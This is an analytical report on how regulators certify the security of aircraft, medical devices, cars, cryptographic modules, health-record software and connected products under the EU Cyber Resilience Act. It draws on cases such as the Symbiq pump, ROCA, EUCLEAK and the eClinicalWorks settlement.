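A secure aircraft also has to exchange data with insecure systems. Pilots and controllers send some clearances as text messages, and GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a separate report with the same title, found that an attacker could intercept or forge them because the applications have only weak checks on who sent a message. An attacker could, for instance, send a false message cancelling a clearance, and a cockpit display that showed it would be meeting its requirements. Improving the aircraft's software alone can't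 solve this, because both ends of the link have to change.

### Part-IS and the office computers

The European Union's security rules cover aviation organisations as well as aircraft. The rules for organisations, known as Part-IS, require them to run an information security management system, which is a set of procedures for finding security risks, reducing them and responding to incidents. Part-IS has applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since 16 October 2025. It has also applied to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and the authorities themselves since 22 February 2026 (Papageorgiou, 2026, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*).

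These rules can cover an ordinary office computer if an attack on it could endanger a flight. One example is a manufacturer's build server, where finished programs are assembled. An attacker who altered a program there could affect every aircraft that loaded it, and a mechanic who checked the part number might not notice. The rules can also cover maintenance records, since a false entry could keep a worn part in service. EASA's *Information Security (Part-IS)*, a set of answers to companies' questions, explains that the rules use the term "information security" rather than "cybersecurity" because they cover paper records as well as digital ones.

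Many large companies already hold certificates for ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security. EASA will give credit for such a certificate only if the company has added aviation safety to the risks it manages. A maintenance company, for example, has to be able to rank a list of torque settings above a customer database, which a bank's security staff would not do. A company that poses no security risk to flight, such as a maker of aircraft carpets, can ask for an exemption, which the authority reviews from time to time.

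Like the aircraft rules, Part-IS covers information security only where aviation safety is at stake. In September 2025 ransomware disabled check-in software supplied by Collins Aerospace, and staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports had to process passengers by hand. The attack stranded travellers but did not endanger any aircraft in flight, so safety rules do not address most of the damage it caused.

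### From the Symbiq warning to section 524B

In 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using the Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, the first time it had done so for any device because of a security flaw. This was a strongly worded recommendation, although Leverett and colleagues call it an order. Hospira had already stopped making the pump for other reasons, and the FDA knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed. The FDA advised hospitals that could not replace their pumps at once to disconnect them from the network. That would block attacks over the network but add a safety risk, because staff would have to update each pump's list of drugs and dose limits by hand, and the FDA warned that they might make mistakes.

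According to Leverett and colleagues, device makers said that hospitals should block attacks at the edge of their networks, while hospitals wanted devices that could withstand attack. The Mayo Clinic wrote its own security requirements for suppliers, but few hospitals could afford to do the same.

A pacemaker update showed how hard it can be to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of fixing the flaw. In 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm, bet that shares in St Jude Medical would fall and then announced flaws in its pacemakers. St Jude sued for defamation. The next year the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 of the pacemakers in the United States. The update required other equipment to prove it was authorised before communicating with a pacemaker. The FDA estimated from earlier updates that there was a 0.003 percent chance the update would make a pacemaker stop working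 altogether, which would have meant about 14 failures if every patient had accepted it. Nobody could estimate the chance of an attack, because the FDA had no reports of one on a patient's pacemaker. The FDA left the decision about installing the update to patients and their doctors.

Congress settled part of the argument in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the device law. It applies to a "cyber device", which is broadly one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads this widely. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation*, a device with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth counts even if nobody has connected it to a network. The maker must do three main things:

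- Give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them.
- Design, develop and maintain the device so as to give reasonable assurance that it is secure, and supply updates, on a regular cycle for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones.
- Provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

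The bill of materials helps a maker trace flaws in code it did not write, which normal test records do not. Suppose somebody discovers a flaw in a free library that handles wireless messages. The pump's own tests all passed, so without a list its maker might take weeks to find out which of its products contain that version, whereas with one it can search. The list does not repair the flaw, and the maker still has to work out whether an attacker could reach the flawed code in its particular pump.

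The FDA can now refuse a device because of its security alone. A maker that fails to keep up its security procedures after sale also commits a prohibited act. US law requires device makers to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, whereas the EU now requires makers of many ordinary connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

The FDA's current guidance on how to comply dates from February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a minor revision of the June 2025 version, made mainly to tie security to the clauses of ISO 13485 that the FDA had just made binding. This makes security part of the same quality system as everything else. In the guidance, the FDA leaves the choice of technical measures to manufacturers, but expects them to model threats, which means working out who might attack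 the device and how, and to commission penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. These are notable additions to a regime that otherwise relies on testing whether the software meets its requirements.

### Illumina and the cost of false assurances

Manufacturers can also face penalties from outside the FDA. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the US government. The government alleged that the company had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming that its software met security standards. A former employee brought the case and received a share of the money. Illumina did not admit liability.

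The Department of Justice did not need to show that an attacker had ever used the flaws, because the alleged fraud was in the assurances. As Morgan Lewis points out, the complaint and settlement relied on the older rules for quality systems, not on section 524B. Section 524B makes such cases easier for prosecutors to bring, since every submission for a cyber device now includes statements about security that could turn out to be false. The threat of such a case applies only to companies that sell to the government or receive its money, but in health care that is a large group.

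### Devices already in use

Section 524B applies when a manufacturer asks the FDA for permission to sell a device, so it does not cover a pump that the FDA cleared in 2015 and the maker has not changed since. Hospitals keep expensive equipment for many years, often after support for its operating system has ended.

Old designs are harder to regulate when the maker wants to change them. Morgan Lewis notes that the law makes no exception for such devices and that the June 2025 guidance did not explain how they could comply. If an old pump's processor is too weak for modern encryption, its maker might have to redesign the hardware to get clearance for an improvement to the dose calculator, and may well decide to leave the calculator as it is. A strict rule for new submissions can therefore keep a less safe version in use, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted. A lighter test for old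 designs, however, would let makers keep selling equipment they know they cannot defend against attacks.

### Cars

Car regulators have gone furthest in treating security as a continuing duty. UN Regulations 155 and 156, adopted in 2020, make this a condition of type approval, the official approval of a model before sale. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its system of managing attacks across a vehicle's life. It must also report to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates, so that the manufacturer knows which version each car runs and whether an update affects anything the authority approved. The European Union has applied Regulation 155 to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol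 Macan there in 2024 because its older electronics did not comply. The United States does not use type approval for cars and has not adopted the regulations.

### Do the measures reduce attacks?

There is little direct evidence that these rules have prevented successful attacks. GAO knew of no reported attack that had succeeded against an aircraft's avionics, but none had been reported before the FAA wrote its first special condition either, so this cannot show how much the conditions helped. GAO judged the FAA's procedures favourably against good practice, but did not test whether the resulting aircraft are harder to break into. In medicine, section 524B is too recent to have changed most of the equipment in hospitals, and the best-documented harm came from an attack on a laboratory's IT systems, which the law does not cover.

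The best evidence comes from an older, simpler rule: the European Union required new cars sold from 1998 to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The Engine Immobiliser*, compared thefts of Dutch cars by model and year of manufacture. They estimated that the device cut the risk of theft by about half between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Mandatory security can therefore work, at least when the rule requires a specific protection and the police count the crimes. Newer rules mostly require a process instead of a specific protection, and attacks on medical pumps or aircraft are so rare, or so seldom noticed, that a similar study would have almost no cases to count. The immobiliser's benefit was also not permanent, because thieves learned to defeat some of the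 systems.

With AI, it takes less work to find and exploit flaws in software. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before release, and a manufacturer can search its own source code, which most attackers do not have. This advantage shrinks the longer a product takes to update, so it is smallest for certified products. If engineers accepted a risk in 2023 because attacking the device would take a skilled team months of work, that decision may already be wrong. Airlines review the threats to their newer aircraft every year, and the makers of newer medical devices must watch for flaws. But an FAA type certificate and an FDA clearance have no expiry date, and neither lapses when attacks become easier.

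## What happened when office and IT software was certified?

Certification has caught false security claims in ordinary software and given buyers a minimum standard. But the certificates covered less of each product than many buyers assumed, and they went out of date whenever the maker changed the program. Some makers also allegedly rigged the tests. Most of the evidence comes from security certificates for IT products and from the American scheme for electronic health records. The software that runs medical-device factories is a useful comparison, because the device makers must show that it works but nobody certifies it.

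### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) lists databases, operating systems, firewalls and smart cards among the usual candidates. More than thirty countries belong to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, and American agencies need certified products for national security systems. An evaluation takes four steps:

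1. The maker writes a security target, a document that states what the product's security functions do and which parts of the product the evaluation will cover. It often starts from a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one kind of product, such as network devices.
2. The maker chooses and pays a private laboratory that a national authority has licensed.
3. The laboratory checks the maker's documents, tests the product and looks for known weaknesses.
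4. The national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a short report, but not the laboratory's full findings.

The process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of how evaluations fail. Patel is a former evaluator at an American laboratory.

Many countries grade evaluations by evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how well the product resists attack. A version of Windows was certified at level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Few companies connected to the internet could guarantee that. The American scheme has dropped the levels and evaluates every product in a category against the same protection profile.

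A certificate applies to one version of the product in one configuration, and the maker can further narrow what the evaluation covers. If the security target leaves logins to a separate directory server, the evaluation does not cover logins. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect any malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, where most attackers would start.

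### What evaluators catch

Evaluators are good at finding products that don't do what their makers claim. In Patel's example, a security target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, and the evaluator tries each one and finds that the device supports only nine. Another maker might claim that its device rejects forged digital certificates, but the device accepts one that the evaluator has deliberately broken. Evaluators also set up the product from the maker's manual, and sometimes find that the steps don't work or that a security setting disappears when the device restarts.

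Few buyers could do this testing themselves, and the maker has to fix the product or withdraw the claim before getting the certificate. Patel describes kinds of failure but does not estimate how often each occurs.

The search for unknown weaknesses is much shallower. In evaluations based on a protection profile, the laboratory searches public sources for known flaws and tries attacks based on what it finds. It assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. A buyer who reads "penetration testing" in the report may expect something more thorough. Researchers defeated one certified PIN pad, the kind shops use for card payments, by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside.

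### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Laboratories examine the chips in smart cards and security keys far more closely, and they assume a skilled attacker. Even so, they missed two serious flaws in software from the chip maker Infineon.

An RSA key, which people use to sign documents and protect data, depends on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone can see their product, but working back to the primes should take longer than any attacker has. Infineon's library chose its primes in a special form:

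p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, so only k and a are secret. A 256-bit prime of this form contains only about 99 bits of randomness. In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that this flaw, which they called ROCA, let an attacker recognise such keys from their public half and break many of them. Breaking a 2048-bit key would take one processor core about 100 years in the worst case, or a thousand cores about five weeks.

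The library was in Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens use to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues, some of whom work at the same university, traced how the warning spread. An Austrian provider reported the flaw to EU governments in June 2017 and named two affected products, but not Estonia's card, which used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned that its cards were vulnerable only in early September, shortly before municipal elections. Certificates describe products, so officials could not easily look up every product that shared a component. Using their own tool, Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

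In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a timing flaw in Infineon's library. When the library signed a message, one step took slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others. Somebody who had the chip could open its casing, measure its electromagnetic emissions and work out the secret key. The flaw affected YubiKeys, small devices that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. By NinjaLab's count, it had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of scrutiny.

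Those 80 evaluations probably gave fewer than 80 independent chances to find the flaw, because a laboratory that evaluates a smart card may rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside. The attack needs physical access, costly equipment and skill, so a YubiKey remains much safer than a password. But laboratories at these levels are supposed to look for this kind of leak, so the narrow scope of the evaluations does not excuse missing it.

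A certification requirement can even create a flaw. The blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) describes a YubiKey model for government buyers that was less secure than the ordinary one. The American standard FIPS 140 requires a cryptographic module to test itself when it starts. On this model, the self-test left behind predictable data, which the key then used in its first supposedly random numbers. Yubico replaced the affected keys in 2019.

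### What thousands of certificates show

Janovsky and colleagues collected the public records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used a program to match them to products in the main American database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7 percent. That is a minimum, because the program could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. Among those 684, the share is 53 percent, which is probably too high for certified products in general, because products often enter the database only after somebody reports a flaw in them.

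About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities became public before the product got its certificate, and the rest afterwards. Some of the earlier ones may have been in parts that the laboratory did not examine, and the maker may have fixed others in the certified version. The most common weaknesses, such as buffer overflows (writing past the end of a reserved area of memory), were similar to those in open-source programs.

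The researchers also tested whether products certified under closer scrutiny had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. The assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Its correlation with their average severity was −0.28. Six of the nine individual requirements examined, including those for test coverage and vulnerability analysis, had similar correlations with severity, from −0.24 to −0.35.

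These correlations are modest, though Janovsky and colleagues call them strong. They may also reflect differences in the companies and products that undergo deeper evaluation. The study excluded smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database, and did not compare certified products with uncertified ones. It therefore gives some reason to prefer a deeper evaluation to a shallow one, but does not measure what certification itself achieves.

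### FIPS 140 and the price of a patch

FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the chips and program libraries that encrypt data and handle keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security centre. Independent laboratories test each module, and the programme reviews their reports (NIST, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, 2016). Federal agencies that need encryption must use validated modules, and NIST treats data encrypted any other way as unprotected.

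This rule has driven a lot of home-made encryption out of government systems, and the blog 808bits, which is critical of the scheme, still considers it a sensible minimum for buyers. Modules in separate hardware also make a key harder to steal. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on security engineer Ryan Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, gives the example of attackers who obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access to customers' email. The key had leaked from its isolated environment through operational failures, which is much harder when a key cannot leave its hardware.

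A validation covers the module, not the software around it. Some modules depend on a program called U-Boot, which checks the rest of the software when a device starts. Researchers at the security company Binarly recently found flaws in how U-Boot reads the files it is checking, though the encryption itself was sound. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* argues that buyers should use the certificate as a list of questions to ask the maker. Hurst discloses in the piece that he advises Binarly.

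Changes to certified software are the larger problem. When the maker of a certified firewall releases a security patch, each customer can install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Common Criteria lets makers extend a certificate to minor changes through maintenance updates. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates that followed the discovery of a vulnerability. One kept a vulnerable feature in the product, with an instruction to users to leave it off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. In several, a flaw was described as outside the evaluated part of the product, with the reasons given in a non-public report.

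Hurst examined 415 modules validated under the current edition, FIPS 140-3, and found no recorded public update for 324 of them, or 78 percent. Many of these validations are recent, so some modules may not have needed an update yet. Peter Hesse, a reader of the post, blamed the rules, saying a maker that changes the code may face an expensive new validation that takes a year or more.

Validation delays new encryption methods as well. Governments want to move to methods that quantum computers should not be able to break. OpenSSL, a free library used in many products, added two of them in April 2025, but validation came only in November 2026, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). Those 19 months include the laboratory's work as well as NIST's review. Of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst counted that December, 23 covered either method. Customers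 whose supplier has built an older version of OpenSSL into its product must also wait for the supplier to update the product.

The queue has become shorter. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people were working on them. NIST planned at the time to clear the queue by the middle of 2026, but its *Modules In Process List* still contained 181 modules on 30 November 2026. NIST was not responsible for every delay, since about 50 of the 172 modules listed by name were waiting for testing laboratories to answer NIST's comments.

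FIPS certificates expire, unlike an aircraft's type certificate. By the end of September 2026, thousands issued under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, had lapsed. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 21 September as the last day for those still active, and Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026) reported the change that day. Under NIST's rules, agencies may keep these modules in existing systems but should not put them in new ones, even if nobody has found a fault in them. Expiry forces makers to return for a fresh review, but it also takes sound modules off the market while their replacements wait for review.

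### Health records and the sixteen drug codes

In 2009 Congress decided to pay American doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they used certified products. A federal health technology office (ONC) sets the criteria. To get a product certified, its maker pays an authorised laboratory and certification body and demonstrates functions such as prescribing drugs electronically, checking for allergies and exporting a patient's data. The scheme spread the technology quickly, and by 2015 about 96 percent of acute-care hospitals had a certified system.

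The test proved easy to game. To pass, a product had to use standard drug codes, so that other systems could read its prescriptions correctly. The US Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest suppliers, had typed the 16 codes in the test directly into its program instead of building software that could look up any code in the full list. The government also alleged that the product sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for dangerous drug combinations.

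In May 2017 the company and several of its staff agreed to pay $155 million without admitting liability. The case fell under the False Claims Act because doctors had collected federal money for using a product that did not meet the criteria. The certifier had not found the problem. Brendan Delaney, a technician who had worked with the software for New York City, brought the case and received about $30 million of the settlement.

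The government made similar allegations against other suppliers. Greenway Health paid $57 million in 2019 to settle claims that it had altered the software it used in the test. NextGen paid $31 million in 2023 over claims that it had relied on an extra product designed only to run the test scripts. Neither admitted liability. Three settlements among hundreds of certified suppliers don't show that cheating was common. But all three got their certificates, so the test did not stop the kind of conduct the government alleged.

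Evidence on patient safety is mixed, and little of it concerns certification itself. Leverett and colleagues noted in 2017 that unsuitable record systems had been associated with rising mortality. A 2018 study by Sunny Lin and colleagues found that death rates in American hospitals were higher soon after they adopted record systems, and lower as the systems matured.

A team led by David Classen tested the systems more directly by giving hospitals simulated patients with potentially harmful drug orders and counting how many orders the software flagged. On average, it flagged 54 percent in 2009 and 66 percent in 2018, so it still missed about a third nine years after Congress began paying for certified products. Hospitals configure these systems themselves, so two hospitals with the same certified product can get different results, which a certifier can't measure by testing the maker's demonstration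 copy.

Certifiers also accepted weak evidence that the products were easy to use. In 2015 Raj Ratwani and colleagues read the usability reports of 41 certified suppliers. Fourteen suppliers had not described how they designed for users, although the criteria required it, and only nine had tested their product on at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds.

ONC later required makers to test their products in real use each year, which is harder to prepare for than a fixed demonstration, and to publish the results. In December 2025, however, it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising seven others, to cut makers' costs and concentrate on exchanging data between systems. Some criteria are redundant because they cover functions that were rare in 2009 but are now standard in every product. The case for removing safety and security criteria is weaker, because buyers cannot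 easily check those qualities during a sales demonstration.

### The software that runs a device factory

Device makers use ordinary business software to train staff, track complaints and control machines. Since the 1990s the FDA has required them to validate this software for its intended use. The FDA does not approve the software or deal with its supplier, but an FDA inspector may later ask to see the device maker's validation records.

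The rule was short, but companies did not know how much evidence inspectors would expect, and inspectors could criticise a missing record more easily than a badly chosen test. Many companies therefore wrote step-by-step test scripts for every program and kept signed screenshots of each step, even for programs that could hardly affect a patient. This work discouraged them from installing updates or replacing manual steps with software, though automation might have reduced mistakes.

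The FDA published its final Computer Software Assurance guidance in September 2025, three years after the draft. It asks the company to identify how it uses each software function, then judge whether a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably endangers a patient or user. That judgment determines how much testing the function needs.

Suppose a pump factory uses one program to control the temperature of its sterilising oven and another to remind staff about training. If the oven program fails, contaminated pumps could reach patients, so the company should write detailed tests in advance and keep the results. If the reminder program fails, a supervisor will probably notice that someone's training is late, so an employee could try out the main functions without a script and write a short, dated note of what they tested, what went wrong and what they concluded. The company can also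 rely partly on the supplier's testing and keep the program's logs instead of screenshots.

The guidance is only a little over a year old, so its effect on costs and faults is still unclear. It is also non-binding, and a cautious company may keep collecting screenshots. But ISO 13485, which is now part of the FDA's regulation, also requires effort in proportion to risk, so a company that tests its reminder program lightly can cite the regulation as well as the guidance.

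### Why the same problems return

| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140 | US health records | Device makers' business software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Maker | Maker chooses the laboratory, then NIST reviews | Maker | No outside assessor, but the FDA may inspect |
| What the finding covers | One version in one configuration | One version of the module, in its approved mode | The functions in the criteria | The company's own use of the program |
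| After an update | Maintenance update or new evaluation | New submission to NIST | Certificate can often carry over | Company judges the risk |

The maker pays the assessor in all three certification schemes. Leverett and colleagues warned that companies seeking a certificate to help sell a product will look for the least demanding laboratory, and that governments set up Common Criteria partly to prevent this. Janovsky and colleagues think the conflict of interest survived. Payment alone does not fully explain the problem, because device makers also pay fees to the FDA but cannot choose a different regulator. NIST's review limits shopping around in the same way, but it also contributes to the queue. Licensing laboratories is cheaper for the state, as delegation is in aviation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also rely on outside assessors for some classes of ordinary software.

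Publishing a test in advance helps both honest and dishonest companies. Patel advises makers to run the laboratory's published tests on their own product first, because this finds errors early and cheaply. But publication also let one supplier see which 16 drug codes it would need. An assessor can keep the requirements public and still vary the inputs, for example by drawing drug codes at random from the full list on the day of the test.

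Narrow scope and frozen versions are harder to change, because a laboratory can vouch only for what it examined. The health-record scheme often lets a certificate carry over to a new version, which allows quick updates, but then nobody outside the company may have tested the version that hospitals run. As a partial remedy for security products, Patel suggests a command that shows whether the device is still in its certified configuration, so that an administrator would know when the certificate had stopped applying.

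## How far does the EU's Cyber Resilience Act extend product regulation to ordinary software?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2847) extends product regulation further than any earlier law, to almost all software that companies sell for connected devices. But it requires much less evidence before sale than aviation or medical-device regulators do, and for most programs the maker alone judges whether they comply. Makers must already report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Nearly all their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

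### Which software counts as a product

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. This includes standalone software such as operating systems, spreadsheet programs and phone games, as well as components that one company sells to another. A free app counts if its maker earns money from it in another way, such as by requiring personal data to use for advertising.

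The Act treats an online service as part of a product if the product's maker provides the service and the product needs it for one of its functions. An example is the server that lets a phone open a smart lock. Most other online services are outside the Act. A program that customers use only through a web browser generally isn't a product, and the EU regulates larger cloud companies under a separate directive. The law firm Linklaters reports in its briefing *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that companies preparing for the Act found some of these distinctions unclear. According to another law firm, Noerr, the European Commission issued guidance on such questions in July 2026, including how to classify banking apps.

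The Act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which already have their own security rules, as well as ships' equipment and software made only for defence. It therefore doesn't cover the infusion pump in the hospital described earlier. It covers the appointment software if the hospital installs it, but probably not if staff use it only through a browser. It also covers the security software on the office computers, which falls into one of the stricter classes.

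### Open-source projects

Volunteers write much open-source software, which anyone may read, change and share. Suppose a volunteer maintains a free library that reads image files. She has no duties under the Act, even if she publishes regular releases and companies give money towards her costs. A company that builds the library into a photo editor it sells must check the library with due care, for example by looking for known flaws and a history of security updates. If the company finds a flaw, it must tell her, fix its own product and share any fix it has written.

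A foundation that gives open-source projects lasting support is an "open-source software steward". It must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, it must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development. Authorities may not fine stewards. A company that makes money from its open-source product, however, has the full duties of a manufacturer.

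### What makers must do

The maker begins with a cybersecurity risk assessment, much as a device maker begins with a list of hazards. It then decides which of 13 requirements for the product apply, and must justify any that it leaves out. They include:

- no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale
- secure default settings
- security updates, which consumer products should install automatically unless the user opts out
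- protection against unauthorised access, and encryption of data where relevant
- collection of only the data the product needs
- measures to keep essential functions available during and after an attack
- as few points of entry for attackers as possible.

The first requirement is much easier to meet because it covers only known flaws. A maker of aircraft software has to look for errors systematically and show how thoroughly it tested the code. Under the Act, a program with an undiscovered flaw can comply, though its maker must also test the program's security regularly.

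Eight more requirements cover how makers handle vulnerabilities. The maker must fix flaws without delay, publish information about those it has fixed, give outside researchers a way to report problems and supply security updates free of charge. It must also keep a software bill of materials, but this only has to list the components the product uses directly. If a photo editor uses a library that itself uses another, the list may omit the second library, and a search of the list would then miss a flaw in it.

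The maker must keep handling vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Operating systems and routers should usually get longer support, and buyers must be able to see the end date when buying.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a software maker may stop patching an old version if its users can move to the latest one free of charge and without paying for new hardware or software. If the latest version runs only on newer computers, the maker must keep patching the old one. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a complaint from Ron Elemans that makers must supply free updates for five years without changing which operating systems an app needs, which overstates the rule. Elemans also complains that the five years start again with every purchase. He may be right about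 this, because the requirements apply to each individual product when it goes on the market, but the rules on the support period do not mention downloaded copies.

### Four classes and who checks them

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Note-taking apps, office programs, games | Maker |
| Important, class I (19 categories) | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, antivirus programs, routers | Maker, if it fully applies recognised standards or certification schemes. Otherwise a notified body |
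| Important, class II (4 categories) | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems, tamper-resistant chips | Notified body, or a European certification scheme where one is available |
| Critical (3 categories) | Smart cards, smart-meter gateways | As for class II, unless the Commission requires a European certificate |

A product's class depends on its core function, so an operating system that includes a firewall stays in class I. Makers of open-source products in either "important" class may do the assessment themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

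CrowdStrike's Falcon, the program behind the 2024 outage, could be in class I as software that removes malicious programs or in class II as intrusion prevention software. Unlike class I products, class II products always need an outside check.

### A note-taking app

Suppose a small company sells an app that keeps notes on phones and laptops and copies them between devices through the company's server. It would reach the market in five steps:

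1. Scope: the company sells the app, and the app connects to a network, so it is a product. The server is part of the product, because the copying would fail without it.
2. Class: the list of important products does not include note-taking apps. The app opens links in a small built-in browser. Browsers are in class I, but containing one does not change the app's class.
3. Risks and design: the company considers a stolen phone, an intercepted connection and a break-in at the server. It encrypts the notes, requires a login and tests both.
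4. Support: it lists the app's components, sets up an address for reports of flaws and chooses an end date for support. For a copy sold in December 2027, that would normally be December 2032 or later.
5. Declaration: it completes the technical documentation and signs a declaration that the app complies. It then puts the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, on the declaration or on the app's website.

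Nobody outside the company has examined anything, but the company must keep the documents for at least ten years and show them to an authority that asks with good reason.

The company would not normally have to reassess the app after a security patch or a new menu language. If it later let strangers post into shared notebooks, which it had not foreseen in its risk assessment, a stranger could send a note designed to attack the reader's device. That change would probably be a "substantial modification", and the company would have to assess the app again, still by itself.

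### A firewall

A firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the outside world, is in class II, so its maker needs an outside assessment even if it follows every standard. The maker applies to one outside assessor, called a notified body, and must declare that it has not sent the same application to another. Notified bodies also tell one another which certificates they have refused. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor, as Leverett and colleagues feared companies would, although the maker still chooses its assessor.

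The maker can choose between two main procedures. In one, type examination, the notified body reads the technical documentation, examines samples of critical parts and tests the product, then issues a certificate for that design. Any change that may affect compliance requires an addition to the certificate. The notified body also audits how the maker handles vulnerabilities.

Under full quality assurance, the notified body audits the maker's system for designing, testing and updating its products, and visits the premises as part of the audit. It also reviews the documentation for one model in each category. The maker then declares that its products comply and adds the notified body's number to the CE mark. The maker must tell the notified body about changes to the system and should warn it of a possible substantial modification, but can release routine patches without a new review.

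A company that updates its firewall every month would probably prefer the quality-assurance route. Buyers of certified security products can have to choose between installing a patch and keeping a valid certificate, and this route solves much of that problem. However, a sound quality system does not guarantee a sound product, as Boeing's 737 MAX showed.

The maker could also narrow the risk assessment. The assessment has to cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, which should rule out assumptions such as those made for the certified camera, whose evaluators ignored attackers on its own network. But where a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the maker may limit the product's intended purpose to "trusted environments" or just warn users of the risk. How much this exception weakens the rule will depend on how strictly authorities and notified bodies interpret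 it.

### The first reports

Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to:

- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or a workaround.

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a maker's updates. For these incidents, makers must also submit a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reporting rules cover products already on sale, although most of the Act will apply to those products only if their makers substantially modify them after December 2027. Makers need not report a flaw their own testers find unless there is reliable evidence that somebody has used it in an attack.

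The report goes to ENISA and a national incident response team, which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. It is not public, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a guide from a security company, describes it that way. The maker must separately inform affected users.

The online platform for these reports was not yet available when Brombach wrote on 3 September, but Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that it was live. The deadlines may still be hard to meet. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State said that many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their products, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates*. Finite State has a commercial interest, but the claim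 is plausible because such lists, called software bills of materials, become compulsory only in December 2027.

The Act has seen almost no enforcement yet, and no count of the reports seems to be public. Its articles on fines and market surveillance apply only from December 2027. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are due by September 2028.

### Standards, assessors and the 2027 deadline

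The first European standard to support the Act came out on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets out general principles, and later standards will cover particular kinds of product. A product that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Act only after the EU lists that standard in its Official Journal, and the Commission did not mention a listing in its announcement.

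This matters most for class I. If no listed standard covers password managers by December 2027, every company that sells one in the EU will need a notified body, unless it can use a recognised alternative. National authorities have been able to nominate notified bodies since 11 June 2026, which leaves 18 months to approve enough of them. If there were too few, companies would face a queue like the one for cryptographic modules in the United States. The lawmakers warned of such bottlenecks in the Act.

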